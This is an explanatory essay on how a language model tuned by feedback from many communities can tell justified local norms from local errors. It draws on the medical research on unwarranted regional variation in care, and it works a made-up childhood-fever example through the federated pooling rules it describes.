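# Telling local norms from local errors when many communities fine-tune one AI model

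## Feedback from many communities, and the medical study of regional differences

A large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT and similar assistants, first learns from an enormous amount of text. People called raters then mark which of the model's answers are better, and its developers tune the model toward the answers raters prefer. The raters can come from many communities, meaning groups that each supply feedback as a unit, such as a network of clinics, a country, or the speakers of a language. When developers tune a single model on feedback from all of them, each community uses a model shaped partly by other communities' judgments.

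Communities may disagree because a disease is common in one place and rare in another, or because people want different things from their doctors. A difference in judgment is a local norm if circumstances or values justify it, and a local error if it comes from a mistake, a prejudice, outdated knowledge or a poor standard. A developer would want the shared model to respect local norms without picking up local errors, but receives both as the same sort of data.

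Medicine has had a version of this problem since the 1930s. Doctors in neighbouring towns treat similar patients very differently, and health-services researchers, who study how medical care reaches people, have developed methods for finding which of those differences have good reasons. No published study appears to apply these methods as a set to feedback on AI models. The case for using them there is inferred from the similarity between the two problems, which is only partial.

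### From a rater's choice to a tuned model

The usual tuning method goes by the name of reinforcement learning from human feedback, and Jiang, Liu and Sarkar (2026), in *Vision Paper*, set out its standard form. A rater sees a prompt and two answers and picks one. The developers collect many such picks and fit a reward model to them: a second model that predicts which answers raters prefer. The reward model gives each answer a number, and a formula known as the Bradley–Terry model turns two numbers into a probability:

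P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Here r(A) and r(B) are the scores of the two answers. If the scores are equal, raters should pick A half the time. If A leads by one point, they should pick it about 73% of the time, and if it leads by two points, about 88%. Fitting the reward model means finding the scores that make the raters' actual picks as probable as possible.

In the last stage the shared model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Pushed too far, this can produce strange text that happens to score well, so developers subtract a penalty for drifting away from the model they started with. Training tries to raise the average value of

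r(x, y) − β log( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) )

where x is the prompt, y is the answer, π(y|x) is the probability that the tuned model gives that answer, and π_ref(y|x) is the same probability for the starting model. The number β sets the price of drift. An answer that has become much more likely than it used to be needs a high enough reward to pay for the change.

A more recent method, direct preference optimization, skips the separate reward model and trains the shared model directly on the pairs. For each comparison, both methods use the prompt, the answer the rater preferred, and the answer the rater rejected, but not the rater's reason for the choice.

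### Feedback that stays at home

Jiang and colleagues dispute the assumption, made in most work on these methods, that a developer can gather all the comparisons in one place. A clinician's rating of a diagnostic answer may be hard to separate from a patient's health information, and privacy laws such as the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation restrict what a developer may do with it. Central pools of raters also over-represent English-speaking, Western and high-income people. Jiang and colleagues would like a rural hospital in Kenya or a legal clinic in Bangladesh to contribute judgments while keeping control of its data.

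In the federated version, a central server sends the current model to every community. Each community trains it for a few steps on its own comparisons and sends back only the resulting change to the model. The server averages the changes, giving more weight to communities with more data, and sends out the new model for another round. A community can add random noise to its update before sending it, so that nobody can reconstruct individual judgments from it. In the decentralized version, there is no server, and each community exchanges models with its neighbours.

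In a lighter arrangement, the developer can send candidate answers to each community, which scores them using its own raters or reward model. The developer then needs a pooling rule, a formula that combines the communities' feedback into one training signal.

All these arrangements protect privacy by withholding evidence. A developer who had the comparisons could at least read the prompts on which a community disagrees with the others, but an averaged update or a bare score hides even those. Jiang and colleagues discuss one consequence, which concerns sabotage. The standard defences against poisoned updates assume that honest participants' updates will resemble one another. Where communities want different things, an honest but unusual community can look statistically the same as an attacker, and Jiang and colleagues describe telling the two apart as an open problem. A community that is sincere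 but mistaken is a third case, and there is little reason to expect its updates to stand out from those of the other two.

### What a model might do with disagreement

Alignment means making an AI system behave as people want it to. Pluralistic alignment treats disagreement among people as part of the target, while older methods average it away as noise. In *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, Wu and Bodhwani (2026) reviewed 70 works in and around the field and sorted its aims using a made-up question about whether the city should expand car-free streets.

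Under Overton pluralism, named after the "Overton window" of positions acceptable in public debate, the model presents the range of reasonable views: expand the streets broadly, expand them with exemptions, or keep things as they are. Under steerable pluralism, the model faithfully follows one stated perspective, such as giving priority to people with limited mobility. Under distributional pluralism, the model's answers match the distribution of views in a population. If half of the residents want broad expansion, 30% want exemptions and 20% want no change, the model should give those answers in those proportions.

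Each aim also requires deciding whose views count, and an average over everyone can be badly misleading. Wu and Bodhwani imagine two groups of equal size, one in which 80% of people prefer option A and another in which 20% do. A model that swaps the two groups' percentages still matches the overall figure of 50%.

Distributional pluralism helps very little with local error, since its target is whatever the population thinks. If a quarter of a district's raters hold an outdated belief about fever, a faithful model should repeat that belief a quarter of the time. Steerability has the same gap, because a model can follow a mistaken perspective as faithfully as a sound one. Overton pluralism comes closest to addressing local error, because someone has to establish that a view is relevant or defensible before the model is expected to present it. It is also the least studied of the three aims.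 The stricter part of the survey sorts 29 papers by aim and by whose views they measured, counting some papers more than once. It has 18 entries for distributional pluralism, 16 for steerability and 4 for Overton pluralism. All four Overton entries concern a population as a whole rather than particular countries or groups. The counts cover only the papers the survey's search found. Still, the literature has much more on how to reproduce a community's judgments than on whether a given community's judgment deserves reproducing.

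### Tonsils in England and Vermont

Tonsillectomy, the removal of the tonsils, was routine for children in Britain between the wars. Surgeons performed it on more than 80,000 schoolchildren in 1927, according to *‘A Wicked Operation’?* (Dwyer-Hemmings, 2018). School medical inspections, which began in 1908, brought more and more children to doctors' attention. Many doctors earned a fee for each operation, and according to an influential theory, infected tonsils could spread disease around the body. Nobody had yet run a randomized trial of the operation.

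In 1938 the physician J. Alison Glover published a study of how often children had tonsillectomies in different parts of England. Goodman (2019), in *The Impact of Regional Health Services Research on Health and Health Care*, charted some of Glover's figures. The rate was 5.7 operations per 100 children in Blyth, a town in the north-east, and 2.2 in London. Oxford's rate of 3.1 was about three times Cambridge's rate of 1.0, and it is hard to think of a reason why children's throats would differ that much between two university towns. Across all the areas Glover compared for 1932 to 1936, the highest average rate was more than twelve times the lowest, according to figures in *The impact of new evidence on regional variation in paediatric tonsillectomy* (van Munster, Zamanipoor Najafabadi and colleagues, 2020).

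Glover attributed the differences to medical opinion, since the children lived in similar neighbourhoods and had similar illnesses. The rates were mostly crude, with a breakdown by age and sex in only four regions, so they could not by themselves rule out every difference in need. His argument depends largely on the size of the gap, because a twelvefold difference in illness between similar English districts would also have been remarkable.

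The subject then received little attention until the physician John Wennberg and the statistician Alan Gittelsohn studied it in the United States. In *Small Area Variations in Health Care Delivery*, published in *Science*, Wennberg and Gittelsohn (1973) used a new data system covering the population of Vermont to compare the care that residents of different communities received. They found wide variations between neighbouring communities in medical resources, use of services and spending. They took the variation in use as a sign that doctors were quite unsure which services worked.

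The Vermont team estimated that more than 60% of children in the town of Morrisville had their tonsils removed by the age of 15, compared with fewer than 20% in some other communities. Wennberg gave these figures in the preface to *The Dartmouth Atlas of Children's Health Care in Northern New England*, by Goodman, Morden and colleagues. The team had published this part of the work in the journal *Pediatrics* in 1977. When the researchers showed the figures to Vermont's doctors, rates fell, mostly where they had been high, and Morrisville's became one of the lowest in the state.

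That fall is arguably better evidence than the gap. If Morrisville's children had been sicker, statistics should not have changed how many needed surgery. This is only one town, and an unusually high rate will often drop a little by chance, but a drop from one end of the table to the other would not normally happen by chance.

The wider profession took longer to accept the 1973 findings. *Medical care epidemiology and unwarranted variation* (Goodman and Goodman, 2017) recounts that other researchers first ignored the findings, then attacked them, and accepted them only after further studies had repeated the result. In Maine, an early case, tonsillectomy cost 85 cents per person in communities that did few of them and $4.55 where the operation was popular, according to Dartmouth Medicine, the medical school's magazine. The field now uses the term "unwarranted variation" for differences not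 explained by illness, patients' preferences or medical evidence (Wennberg, 2004).

Some procedures hardly vary in this way, and the usual example is surgery after a hip fracture. Goodman and Goodman explain that doctors recognise and operate on nearly every broken hip, so the local rate of surgery follows the local number of fractures. The decision to remove tonsils is far more a matter of opinion. Van Munster and colleagues collected 21 studies of children's tonsil and adenoid surgery from 12 countries, spanning decades in which trials and guidelines made the criteria for operating much stricter. They found no evidence that the stricter criteria had reduced the variation.

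A regional rate also combines the choices of several people. Schippa, Gaspar and colleagues (2023), in *Attributing practice variation by its sources*, traced treatment for varicose veins through the records of a Dutch insurer with about five million clients. They measured spread as the standard deviation across regions divided by the average. The spread was 0.87 to 0.96 for the chance of a first visit to a specialist, but only 0.14 to 0.25 for the chance of treatment after that visit. Most of the regional difference arose before any specialist had made a decision, and much of it came from family doctors' referrals.

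A similar chain probably lies behind a community's feedback score, running from who uses the assistant, to what they ask, to who rates the answers. The medical researchers have an easier task in one respect, because they can follow a child's health after a tonsillectomy, while a rater's preference between two answers may lead to nothing that anyone could check.

### Three districts and a fever

An invented example combines the two problems. Twelve health districts share one AI assistant that answers parents' questions about children with a fever. Its standard advice is to keep the child at home overnight and go to the clinic in the morning if the fever has not gone. Raters in every district score the assistant's answers to the same hundred questions from 0 to 100, and each district sends the developer only its average. Nine districts send 80, and the other three, North, East and South, each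 send 40. The overall average is 70.

| District | Score | What the raters would rather see | Reason | Kind of difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| North | 40 | A clinic visit and a blood test the same day | Malaria is much more common there | Local norm, from circumstances |
| East | 40 | More care at home | Families prefer it, and raters favour it only where home and clinic are medically comparable | Local norm, from values |
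| South | 40 | More care at home | Raters follow old guidance, since withdrawn because it kept some seriously ill children at home | Local error |

The developer sees the same number, 40, for all three communities. The full comparisons would help distinguish North, whose raters want children to reach the clinic sooner. East and South would still look much the same, because both lean toward keeping children at home. To tell them apart, the developer needs to know which children are safe at home, and a record of which answers the raters preferred does not include that information.

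If the developer tunes the assistant to the overall average, it will probably keep giving the standard advice everywhere. Some children in North will then wait overnight with untreated malaria, and families in East will keep hearing advice they have good reason not to want. Parents in South, however, will get better advice than their own raters asked for. Tuning the answers to each district's scores would serve North and East but would give parents in South the withdrawn guidance.

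## What makes a local difference justified

A developer who wants to keep local norms and discard local errors needs a standard for telling them apart, preferably one chosen before seeing the scores. Medicine's best-known standard is Wennberg's test, which considers illness, medical evidence and patients' preferences. A researcher starts with the whole difference in care between two regions, subtracts what sicker patients and then patients' wishes would account for, and calls the remainder unwarranted.

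### Three classes of care

How much variation is acceptable depends on the treatment, and Wennberg divides care into three classes. Effective care is treatment whose benefits outweigh its risks so clearly that nearly every patient with the condition should get it. The right rate is therefore close to 100% of those patients in every region, and a lower rate means that some are not getting care they should have. *Variation in Use of Medicare Services Among Regions* (Wennberg, 2005) gives the example of eye examinations for people with diabetes, which American guidelines called for at least every two years. In several regions, fewer than half of the diabetic patients on Medicare, the public insurance programme for older Americans, had one. Even the best regions reached only about 75%, well short of the standard.

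Preference-sensitive care involves a trade-off that patients may reasonably settle differently, so the right rate of a treatment is whatever informed patients would choose. For example, many women with early breast cancer can have either the whole breast removed or only the tumour. Removing only the tumour keeps the breast but leaves a risk that the cancer will return there. In the early 1990s, 48% of Medicare patients in Elyria, Ohio, had only the tumour removed, compared with 12% in Columbus, Ohio, and 1% in Rapid City, South Dakota.

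Wennberg thinks it unlikely that women in Elyria simply wanted something different, because in trials that gave patients balanced information about their options, doctors' opinions were a poor guide to what patients wanted. Two group practices, in Denver and Seattle, began giving such information to men with enlarged prostates. Their rate of prostate surgery fell by 40%, to the very low end of the national range, while the rate at a comparison site in Tacoma stayed the same. Two practices and one comparison site cannot establish what informed men would choose everywhere, but the size of the drop is a good reason not to treat a local rate as a local preference. By analogy, raters' choices deserve some of the same suspicion. A rater who favours home care may be reporting what families want, or may be giving an opinion without having asked them.

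Supply-sensitive care consists mostly of repeat visits, tests and hospital stays for people with chronic illnesses, and it accounts for about half of Medicare spending. Doctors have hardly any guidelines on how often to see or admit these patients, so they tend to fill whatever beds and appointments exist. In their last six months of life, patients spent about 6 days in hospital in the regions with the lowest rates and 20 in the region with the highest. In a study Wennberg cites, Elliott Fisher and colleagues followed patients with hip fractures, colon cancer and heart attacks for up to five years. Death rates were higher in the highest-spending fifth of regions than in the lowest-spending fifth, by 5.2% for heart attacks and by less than 2% for the other two conditions. The study didn't assign patients to regions at random, so the extra care may not have caused the extra deaths, but there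 was no sign that it helped. We can therefore doubt that the variation is justified even if we don't know which region provides the right amount of care.

### The leftover problem

Subtraction has an obvious weakness. Whatever the researchers did not measure stays in the remainder, and the remainder is what they call unwarranted.

*Theory and Measurement in the Study of Medical Practice Variation* (Mercuri, 2013) describes a pilot study in which 22 emergency doctors decided how to treat patients in written cases. Clinical guidelines gave an answer to each case, but some versions added a detail about the patient's life. One woman with a sore throat did not need antibiotics according to the guidelines, but she was a nurse practitioner leaving for an isolated community the next day. On average, doctors followed the guidelines in 4.5 cases without such details and in 3.6 with them.

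No insurance record would mention the woman's journey. If a region had many patients like her, a researcher would see heavy antibiotic use but no extra illness, and might well blame poor practice. The pilot was small, and Mercuri did not establish that patients do better when doctors depart from the guidelines. Some of the details were much worse reasons for departing from them, such as the fact that one patient with a minor head injury chaired the hospital board. Measuring every detail would therefore not be enough, because someone would still have to judge which ones are good reasons.

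The thesis also reprints a 2011 review, by Mercuri and Amiram Gafni, of how other researchers distinguish warranted from unwarranted variation. Of 46 articles that used the word "unwarranted" for variation in medical practice, 32 did not explain what makes variation unwarranted, and 18 of those did not cite anyone else's explanation either.

The review identified four explicit accounts of unwarranted variation. Wennberg and Bojakowski both define it as what remains after justified differences are subtracted, although Bojakowski subtracts differences due to "public needs" and medical needs, and concedes that the result is ultimately a matter of judgment. Sepucha and colleagues list causes, among them unequal access, poor communication and misreading of the clinical evidence. Goodman attributes unwarranted variation to the performance of the health system, meaning the quality, appropriateness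 and efficiency of its care. An account that names causes seems the better starting point, because it requires a researcher to find something wrong before calling a difference unwarranted.

Mercuri and Gafni wanted any such account to justify and define each factor it includes, and to explain how to measure the factors and combine them. None of the four accounts did all of this. The largest gap was patients' preferences, since they could find only one study that had examined these as a source of regional variation. So for most of the variation reported in the literature up to 2011, nobody had checked whether it was unwarranted in Wennberg's sense.

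*What is quality in long covid care?* (Greenhalgh, Darbyshire and colleagues, 2024) summarises a later scheme by Sutherland and Levesque, which sorts possible causes of local differences under three headings. Capacity concerns whether an organisation has the resources, and its staff the time, to do the work. Evidence concerns whether guidelines exist and whether clinicians follow them. Agency concerns the people involved, including how engaged clinicians are and what patients choose. The scheme makes it harder to overlook a cause, but sorting a cause under a heading doesn't establish whether it is a good reason for the difference, since agency, for example, covers both a patient's considered choice and a doctor's indifference.

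Greenhalgh and colleagues set out to reduce unwarranted variation among ten British long covid clinics but spent much of their effort explaining the variation. When they began, there were no large treatment trials to provide a standard. The clinics moved closer together on some topics, and the researchers could usually explain the remaining differences, for instance by a clinic's history or its patients' other illnesses. Other illnesses are a reason to treat patients differently, but a clinic's history is a more doubtful one. Some long covid clinics had no doctors on staff, for example, and their history may explain why without showing that the care was good.

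### Euthanasia in the Netherlands

People disagree about what good care is in the case of euthanasia, whereas the discussion so far has assumed agreement. Dutch law permits doctors to perform euthanasia if certain criteria are met, including that the patient requests it and is suffering unbearably with no prospect of relief. *Understanding regional variation in euthanasia using geomedical frameworks* (Groenewoud, Westert and Boer, 2023) reports that euthanasia's share of all deaths was about 25 times higher in the municipalities with the highest rates than in those with the lowest. Part of the difference was associated with age, church attendance, political views, income, self-reported health and the number of volunteers in a municipality. After adjustment for these factors, the rates still differed by a factor of seven or ten (the article gives both figures).

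By the usual method, that remainder would be a candidate for unwarranted variation, but every step of the subtraction is hard to apply to euthanasia. Euthanasia is not effective care in Wennberg's sense, since hardly anyone would say that every eligible patient should have it. Medical need depends on whether suffering is unbearable, and no one has a way to compare that across regions. Patients' preferences don't clearly justify a difference either. Some people want to die because they feel they are a burden to others, and in a survey of the doctors who give the required second opinion, inadequate palliative care was a factor in 10% of requests.

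Loneliness was also associated with euthanasia rates in early versions of the analysis, but Groenewoud and colleagues deliberately left it out. Adjusting for it would have made a high rate look acceptable in a town with many lonely residents, which they compare to excusing a high rate of lung cancer because many people in the area smoke. Statistics alone could not settle the question, because choosing which variables to adjust for amounts to choosing which reasons to accept as justification for a local difference. The researchers did adjust for the number of volunteers, as a stand-in for social cohesion, but questioned in print whether they should have.

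Groenewoud and colleagues conclude that researchers should probably avoid the words "warranted" and "unwarranted" when discussing euthanasia. That seems right as long as the dispute is about euthanasia itself. People may see a municipality with almost no cases as neglecting its patients' wishes or as protecting its patients, and more data about the municipality would not settle which view is right. But on either view, a doctor can still make a narrower mistake, such as believing that the law forbids euthanasia for a particular patient when it does not.

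### What the raters are for

With AI feedback, the standard may be unclear simply because nobody has decided what the raters are there to do. In *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, Coyne (2026) distinguishes three roles for raters in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Raters may extend the designers' judgment to cases the designers have no time to consider. They may provide evidence about facts or about what their community believes and prefers. Or they may have the authority to decide, as a small legislature does, because they represent the public.

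"Error" means something different in each role. The raters in South, the invented district that follows withdrawn guidance on fever, come out differently each time:

| Role of the raters | A rater is mistaken if | South's preference for home care |
|---|---|---|
| Extending the designers' judgment | The designers would have answered differently | An error if the designers disagree, which could equally be true of North's or East's preference |
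| Evidence about facts | The answer is false or the advice does not work | An error, because the old guidance kept seriously ill children at home |
| Evidence about the community's preferences | The community does not hold the view | No error if families in South want what the raters report |
| Authority | The raters do not represent the community, or go beyond what it is reasonable for them to decide | No error if the raters represent South and the decision is properly theirs |

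The raters' role also affects how a developer should treat disagreement. If raters are extending the designers' judgment or reporting facts, wide disagreement suggests that some of them are wrong, and Coyne accepts agreement between raters as a check on quality. If they are reporting preferences or exercising authority, disagreement is expected, and a developer who removes the outliers discards part of what the exercise was meant to collect. OpenAI's researchers stated in 2022 that they were aligning InstructGPT, an early model tuned on human feedback, to their own preferences, and they chose raters partly for agreeing with them. That approach is coherent as long as nobody presents the result as the public's view.

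Coyne recommends splitting the rating task and choosing the raters' role in each part. Raters would give evidence about facts when judging a medication dose, give evidence about preferences when judging offensive language, and hold authority over whether a model should take a stand on a political controversy. For the fever question, raters could judge the factual matter of how often a night at home harms a child with certain symptoms separately from how much trouble a family should take to avoid a very small risk. A single score from 0 to 100 combines the two judgments, even though a rater can be wrong about the danger and still hold a legitimate view about the trouble. Coyne cites one experiment in which separate ratings for each aspect of an answer worked better than an overall rating, but the argument is mainly conceptual, and how raters respond to different instructions is still an open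 question.

### A fixed floor or local convention

Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Position*, argue for a floor that no community's preferences can override. An AI system should aim at competence, meaning roughly that its advice works, but only by accurate, honest and lawful means. Above that floor, they welcome local variation. A system should adapt its language and manners, and also its recommendations where populations weigh things differently, such as how far people rely on family in old age. Bribery is one of their examples of what falls below the floor. In a large international survey, fewer than half of respondents in Iraq and Lebanon said that taking a bribe on duty is never justifiable. A model tuned to local preferences there might help users arrange informal payments.

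Under their test, a difference is legitimate if no external benchmark shows one side to be straightforwardly correct and a model could adopt either side while remaining accurate, competent, honest and lawful. This is close to what a developer needs. South's guidance fails the test because it is inaccurate. East's preference for home care passes as long as home and clinic care really are comparable.

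One objection is that the floor is itself the product of one culture, and Kazeev and Phan concede that committing to external benchmarks is a choice within a tradition. They reply that accuracy can be checked against reality and competence against outcomes, while a view about gender roles can be checked only against people's preferences. This defence works better in some cases than in others, because outcomes show whether advice was competent only after somebody has chosen which outcome to aim for. Kazeev and Phan leave that choice to the user's goal and count disputes about the goal as legitimate differences, so judging competence still involves a good deal of disagreement about values. They give physical punishment of children as an example of a widespread practice that AI should not endorse, but it is lawful at home in more than 130 jurisdictions. The case against it has to rest on evidence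 that it harms children and on the judgment that this harm outweighs whatever parents hope to gain.

In *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence*, Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2024) doubt that there is a common set of values for an AI system to find. They think societies hold together by managing disagreement, partly through a shared sense of what is appropriate. That sense depends on the setting and is often arbitrary. People follow many conventions mainly because others did so before them, and communities enforce norms by showing approval and disapproval. The researchers think a model built to please everyone by a single standard would satisfy no one, so they would prefer many different systems that communities can adapt for themselves.

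This is a good description of how a local standard survives. Groenewoud and colleagues mention a similar theory, developed by Westert and Groenewegen in the 1990s, that doctors in one place come to practise alike partly because they want their colleagues' approval. But convention can preserve a mistake as easily as a value. If everyone at South's clinics follows the withdrawn guidance, a new doctor will learn that following it is appropriate. Leibo and colleagues accept that what is appropriate may not be morally good, and point out that slavery once involved behaviour that people considered appropriate. A developer could use their theory to identify a community's standard, but would need some other test to decide whether the standard is good.

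The floor provides such a test for childhood fever, because a child either recovers safely or does not. It provides almost none for humour or the proper way to address an older person, which depend only on convention.

### Should medical answers match across languages?

Even in medicine, professionals disagree about how much a model's answers should stay the same across languages. *Perspectives on Cross-Lingual Consistency in LLMs for Medical Questions* (Bui, Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 348 people in Germany, Spain and the United States. Respondents chose whether a model's answer to a medical question should rest on scientific knowledge regardless of the language or reflect the medical approaches of the culture associated with that language.

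Among medical professionals, 65% in Germany, 53% in Spain and 43% in the United States wanted the same answer in every language. So did about 61% of researchers in natural language processing, the field that gets computers to handle language. About four in five anthropologists preferred adaptation. Of the six medical and language-processing groups, only the German medical one differed from an even split by more than chance would readily explain. The groups were small, one with 21 members and the others with 47 to 60, so the lack of a clear difference in the other five is only weak evidence that their members are evenly divided.

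The forced choice between consistency and adaptation is a bigger limitation. A sensible respondent might want consistent answers about a drug, which works the same way whatever language the patient speaks, but adapted answers about screening, because guidelines differ between countries. Language is also a poor proxy for community, since a question in Spanish may come from a doctor in Madrid or a health worker in rural Oaxaca. Bui and colleagues point out that nobody has tested whether consistency or adaptation leads to better results for the people asking.

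Bui and colleagues also describe a case that shows a problem with relying on external benchmarks. Dey and colleagues used HealthBench, a test with detailed scoring rules for medical answers, to evaluate a chatbot for women in India with questions about sexual and reproductive health. The chatbot lost marks for dietary advice that suited India because the advice did not match a list of fish sold in the United States. It also lost marks for leaving American federal law out of its advice on breastfeeding. Some of the scoring rules therefore reflected circumstances in the United States rather than a general medical standard.

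### Sorting differences by their reasons

Four kinds of difference in feedback from many communities seem worth distinguishing. This grouping is an inference from the work above, and nobody has tested it on real feedback.

| Kind of difference | What puts a difference here | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Circumstance | Well-informed raters elsewhere would give the same answer if they faced the same local facts | North wants a blood test the same day because malaria is common there |
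| Value | People agree on the facts, but those who must live with the results weigh them differently | East prefers home care where home and clinic are medically comparable |
| Capacity limit | The raters would favour another answer if they had the staff, equipment or money for it | A district prefers home care because its clinic has run out of malaria tests |
| Error | Someone can point to the false belief, prejudice, outdated knowledge or poor standard behind it | South follows guidance that kept some seriously ill children at home |

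A capacity limit is also a circumstance, but it has its own row because the difference should disappear when the shortage does. Whether scarce resources excuse a lower standard is also a separate question.

To call South's score an error, a developer has to identify the withdrawn guidance and the reason for its withdrawal. If a difference fits none of the rows, the developer should label it unexplained, rather than an error, until someone finds the reason for it or whoever is responsible for disputed cases rules on it. Some real errors will therefore go unrecognised for a while. That could be serious for a question like childhood fever, and a developer might reasonably give the more cautious advice in the meantime without claiming to know that the community is wrong.

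The distinction between values and errors applies to reasons, and one district may have several reasons for its preference. East's preference counts as a value only where home and clinic care are comparable and families know the risks. If East's raters also began to favour home care for a feverish baby with a stiff neck, families' preference would no longer be enough to justify the difference. South probably has some families who would choose home care even after reading the current guidance. If so, its score of 40 reflects both error and value, and correcting the raters' medical knowledge might raise it to 60 rather than 80.

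## What current pooling rules do with a mistaken community

A developer can train on South's score without knowing why it is low. The rule for pooling the districts' scores determines how much South's withdrawn guidance affects the advice parents get everywhere else.

Fitting one reward model to everyone's comparisons is already a pooling rule. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) surveys research that treats it as a kind of election. Given enough data, the reward model ranks answers as a Borda count would, by how often raters would prefer each one to a randomly chosen alternative. This favors answers that most people find acceptable over divisive ones. Many developers first reduce the raters' choices on each pair to a majority vote, which amounts to Copeland's rule, ranking answers by how many head-to-head contests they win. A small community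 then has no effect on any pair where the other raters clearly agree, whether its view is mistaken or, like North's view on malaria, correct.

### Average, minimum and maximum

When communities send the server only scores, the simplest pooling rules take the average, the minimum or the maximum. Srewa, Zhao and Elmalaki (2025), in *A Systematic Evaluation of Preference Aggregation in Federated RLHF for Pluralistic Alignment*, start from a formula by Park and colleagues that covers all three:

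R = (1/α) log( (1/N) Σ exp(α r_i) )

Here r_i is community i's score, N is the number of communities and R is the pooled reward. When α is close to zero, R is the average. A large positive α moves R towards the highest score, and a large negative α moves it towards the lowest.

Suppose South and two of the nine ordinary districts score the assistant on one question with two possible answers, the current guidance and the withdrawn guidance. In South, 80% of raters favour the withdrawn guidance, and in each of the other two districts 20% do. A district's score is 1 minus the gap between that percentage and the percentage of the time the model gives the withdrawn guidance. A model that gives it 10% of the time therefore scores 0.3 in South and 0.9 in each of the other two districts. A model that matches South's 80% scores 1.0 in South and 0.4 in each of the others.

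| Pooling rule | Model that gives withdrawn guidance 10% of the time | Model that copies South | Model with the higher reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 0.70 | 0.60 | Mostly current guidance |
| Minimum | 0.30 | 0.40 | Copy of South |
| Maximum | 0.90 | 1.00 | Copy of South |

The minimum rule is meant to keep any community from being neglected, so it bases the reward on the least satisfied community. If training could settle on any percentage, it would settle at 50%, halfway between South and the others. Under the maximum rule, an answer earns full reward if one community fully approves of it, however badly it suits the others. Averaging does best here and would settle at 20%, but only because the two districts with better guidance outnumber South. If South were right and the other two wrong, averaging would settle on their mistaken answer.

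### Extra weight for the worst-served community

Srewa and colleagues wanted a compromise between averaging, which can neglect a minority, and the minimum rule, which can hold everyone else back. Their adaptive rule begins by measuring how unequal the communities' scores are:

fairness index = average over questions of 1 / (1 + (s/m)²)

For each question, m is the mean of the communities' scores and s is their standard deviation. Equal scores give an index of 1. If the index is at least 0.9, the server takes a plain average. Otherwise it gives each community a coefficient based on its past scores, h_i, and uses the coefficients to pool the current ones:

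α_i = exp((1 − h_i)/T) / Σ_j exp((1 − h_j)/T)

R = log( (1/N) Σ exp(α_i r_i) )

The temperature T controls how sharply the coefficients favour low scorers, and Srewa and colleagues set it to 0.1.

If the current and past scores are both 0.9, 0.9 and 0.3, the mean is 0.7 and the standard deviation is about 0.28, so the index is about 0.86 and the adaptive formula applies. South's coefficient is e⁷ / (e⁷ + 2e), or about 0.995, and the other two districts' coefficients are about 0.0025 each. A rise of 0.1 in South's score raises the pooled reward by about 0.04, while the same rise in an ordinary district's score adds less than 0.0001. The model that copies South now gets a pooled reward of 0.45, compared with 0.11 for the model that mostly gives the current guidance.

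The rule favours the outlier whatever the reason for its low score. If the third district were North instead of South, every number would be the same.

Srewa and colleagues tested the rule on Gemma-2B, a small open model, using 2,554 multiple-choice questions from the Pew Research Center's Global Attitudes Surveys. Each country was a separate client. One question was whether Germany has too much, too little, or about the right amount of influence in the European Union. The shared model had to estimate how a typical group's answers would divide among the options or, in another version, rank the options by popularity. A small predictor called PluralLLM estimated each country's own answers, and the country's score was the similarity between that estimate and the shared model's output.

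The adaptive rule did best overall on the ranking task when training used a score that gave extra credit for placing the most popular options correctly. The average score across countries was 0.61, compared with 0.58 under plain averaging, 0.53 under the minimum rule and 0.50 before this stage of training. The fairness index was 0.95, compared with 0.92 under averaging. Srewa and colleagues also describe the adaptive rule as best for the worst-served country, but in their results table that country's ranking score is 0.45 under the adaptive rule and 0.47 under averaging.

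In the other version of the task, the adaptive rule and averaging often gave identical results, probably because of the cut-off. On two of the three measures used to train for that task, the index was already 0.97 or 0.98 before this stage began, so the server would have been averaging nearly all the time.

In all these results, success means matching each country's answers. That is reasonable for a question about Germany's influence, which has no correct answer. On the fever question, however, a model scores 0.3 for South if it mostly offers the current guidance and a perfect 1.0 if it reproduces South's mistake. The measure therefore counts learned errors as successes, so the experiment cannot show how well the rule handles a mistaken community.

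### A higher cut-off

Srewa, Zhao and Elmalaki (2026) revised the rule in *APPA*. A community's history is now a running average, weighted 80% to the old value and 20% to the latest score, so one unusual round has less effect. The cut-off rises from 0.9 to 0.99, which keeps the adaptive formula in use for most of training. They tested this version on three small models and added a dataset of opinions from American demographic groups.

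The rule's largest gain over averaging was 28%, for the worst-served country when Gemma ranked the Pew options. That country's score rose from 0.359 to 0.461, and the average over all countries rose from 0.469 to 0.511. The minimum rule did better when the smallest model, Qwen3-0.6B, predicted the American groups' answers, averaging 0.82 compared with 0.78.

A higher cut-off also gives a mistaken community more influence. As the shared model moves towards South, the districts' scores become more alike and the index rises, until it reaches the cut-off and the server goes back to averaging. If the fever question were the only one and there were no penalty for drift, the model would end up giving the withdrawn guidance about 22% of the time with a cut-off of 0.9 and about 42% with a cut-off of 0.99.

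The original example, with nine districts at 80 and three at 40, has an index of about 0.94. The 2025 rule would average those scores. The 2026 rule would give North, East and South coefficients of about 0.32 each and the other nine about 0.006 each. An answer recommending more care at home would please East and South but displease North. The shared model would probably drift towards recommending more home care, although North's children need to reach a clinic sooner.

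A low score may not reflect what a community thinks. Many countries answered only some of the Pew questions, so PluralLLM estimated the missing answers from others. Srewa and colleagues call these estimates a proxy "ground truth" and use them for both training and evaluation. If the estimates for a country are wrong, the adaptive formula can give those errors extra weight.

### A reward model for each community

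Another approach keeps the communities' standards apart. Lu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Replacing Parameters with Preferences*, developed a method for models that answer questions about images. Each client, such as a hospital, trains a reward model on its own comparisons and sends it to the server. The clients then jointly train a router, a small network that decides how much each reward model should count for a particular question and answer:

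R_mix(x, y) = Σ_k w_k(x, y) R_k(x, y)

R_k is client k's reward model, and the weights w_k add up to 1. The clients adjust the router until the mixed reward predicts their recorded preferences as well as possible. While tuning the shared model, the server picks one reward model at a time to score each answer and keeps updating the router.

This could help North if the router learned to use North's reward model for questions from places with malaria. It could equally learn to use South's for fever questions, especially if South supplied most of the fever comparisons. The router is trained to predict preferences, so it is rewarded for predicting a mistaken preference accurately. Lu and colleagues largely avoid this problem because they use visual questions where the better answer is the more accurate one.

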